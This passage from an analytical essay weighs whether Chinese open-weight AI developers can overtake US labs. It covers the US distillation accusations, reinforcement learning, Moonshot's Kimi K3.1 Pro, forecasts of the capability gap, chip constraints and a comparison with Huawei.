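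Revenue also affects future capability. Lambert argues in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that only real AI revenue leads to more investment, and he sees the long-term contest as more about economics than ability. If he is right, the revenue gap is more worrying for Chinese developers than a lag of three or four months.

### The distillation dispute

American officials say that distilling US models helped Chinese labs get so close. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models to build competitors.

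Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both accounts treat distillation as a factor, so they differ mostly on how much it helps.

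Lambert argues that training on another model's answers helps less as developers shift to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a checker such as a set of software tests scores the result, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Another model's answers can't replace the model's own attempts. The developer needs thousands of suitable tasks, reliable checkers and a lot of computing power.

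Moonshot's latest model, K3.1 Pro, fits his argument. The company says it is K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding jobs, the score rose from 55.95 to 61.2 percent. Kimi's first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is also hard to explain by copying alone, since no American model had scored as high.

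But reinforcement learning works only if the model already succeeds at a task now and then, and training on distilled answers is a quick way to get it there. A stronger model can also check its answers. So distillation could have saved Moonshot months at the beginning even if it contributed little to the final improvement. Distillation seems more likely to have been one factor among several than the main reason, although only the companies know how much American output they trained on.

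Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated sanctions over distillation after K3 appeared, according to the research firm Trivium China. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would restrict foreign companies from distilling American frontier models. White, in *Eight Days in China*, objects that American businesses are adopting the resulting Chinese models, so the law would harm American developers at least as much as Chinese labs. This is a fair point about users, but it doesn't address the complaint of the labs that paid to train the original models.

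Beijing may restrict the models too. Trivium China discusses reported talks between China's commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) about export controls that could change how Chinese developers release their weights.

### Whether the Huawei pattern fits

Luk's argument depends on whether Chinese developers eventually learn enough to overtake the leaders. Early copying would not count against it, since in his account Huawei also began by copying.

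Luong makes a good case that the gap could close. She argues that wide adoption of Chinese models leads to further development, which leads to more adoption, and that this has let Chinese labs innovate close to the frontier despite limited computing power. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that open models, most of them Chinese, can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If open models started 4.4 months behind and both trends continued, they would catch up in about 11 months.

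But such extrapolations have a poor record. In June 2026, Dborin (*Prediction*, 2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extended a trend in Artificial Analysis scores and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin did not believe the forecast himself. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate tests, the average gap stayed almost flat at just under five months, and he noted that much of the models' overall improvement had been in coding.

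The flat average fits Lambert's view in Interconnects that closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks" and that open models are therefore always catching up. Huawei had an easier target because the telecom industry agrees on a new generation of mobile technology about once a decade, which gives a latecomer years to prepare for a known standard. Anthropic, by contrast, released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 around the beginning of September and Fable 5.2 in November, so a lab that takes three months to match one release is already behind the next.

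Chips are the other difficulty. Blablová and Rahman accept in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese hardware is closing the gap on several measures, but they find that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia. A researcher named Chan told Scientific American that Chinese labs talk about limited computing power "all the time". The reinforcement learning that Lambert describes reduces these labs' dependence on American models but increases their need for chips. Moonshot still reached first place on a major coding test despite these limits, so the shortage has not stopped Chinese labs from following US labs closely.

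Luk's mechanism is learning by doing, but when a model's weights are open, the companies that run it do much of the learning instead of its developer. When a company runs Kimi on its own machines, Moonshot does not see which tasks the model fails at. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own models for most of their customers, so they can learn much more from them. Lambert expects closed labs to train directly on user feedback and calls this the first clear technical area in which they could dominate open models. Luong's feedback loop works only if outside developers publish their improvements, and a company that has adapted Kimi to its own business has little reason to do that. Huawei could learn from its customers because it sold equipment to phone companies, which told it when the equipment broke.

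So far, Chinese open-weight developers resemble Huawei in that they were dismissed as latecomers and then came close to the leaders. Huawei took about fifteen years to go further, and Alibaba released its first Qwen weights only in 2023, so it is too early to rule out that Chinese developers will do the same. Better evidence for the pattern would be a shrinking lag on private tests, or a Chinese model that beats every American one on them at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to the top of the older index in October, but it was already 12 points behind on the newer one before Fable 5.2 came out.
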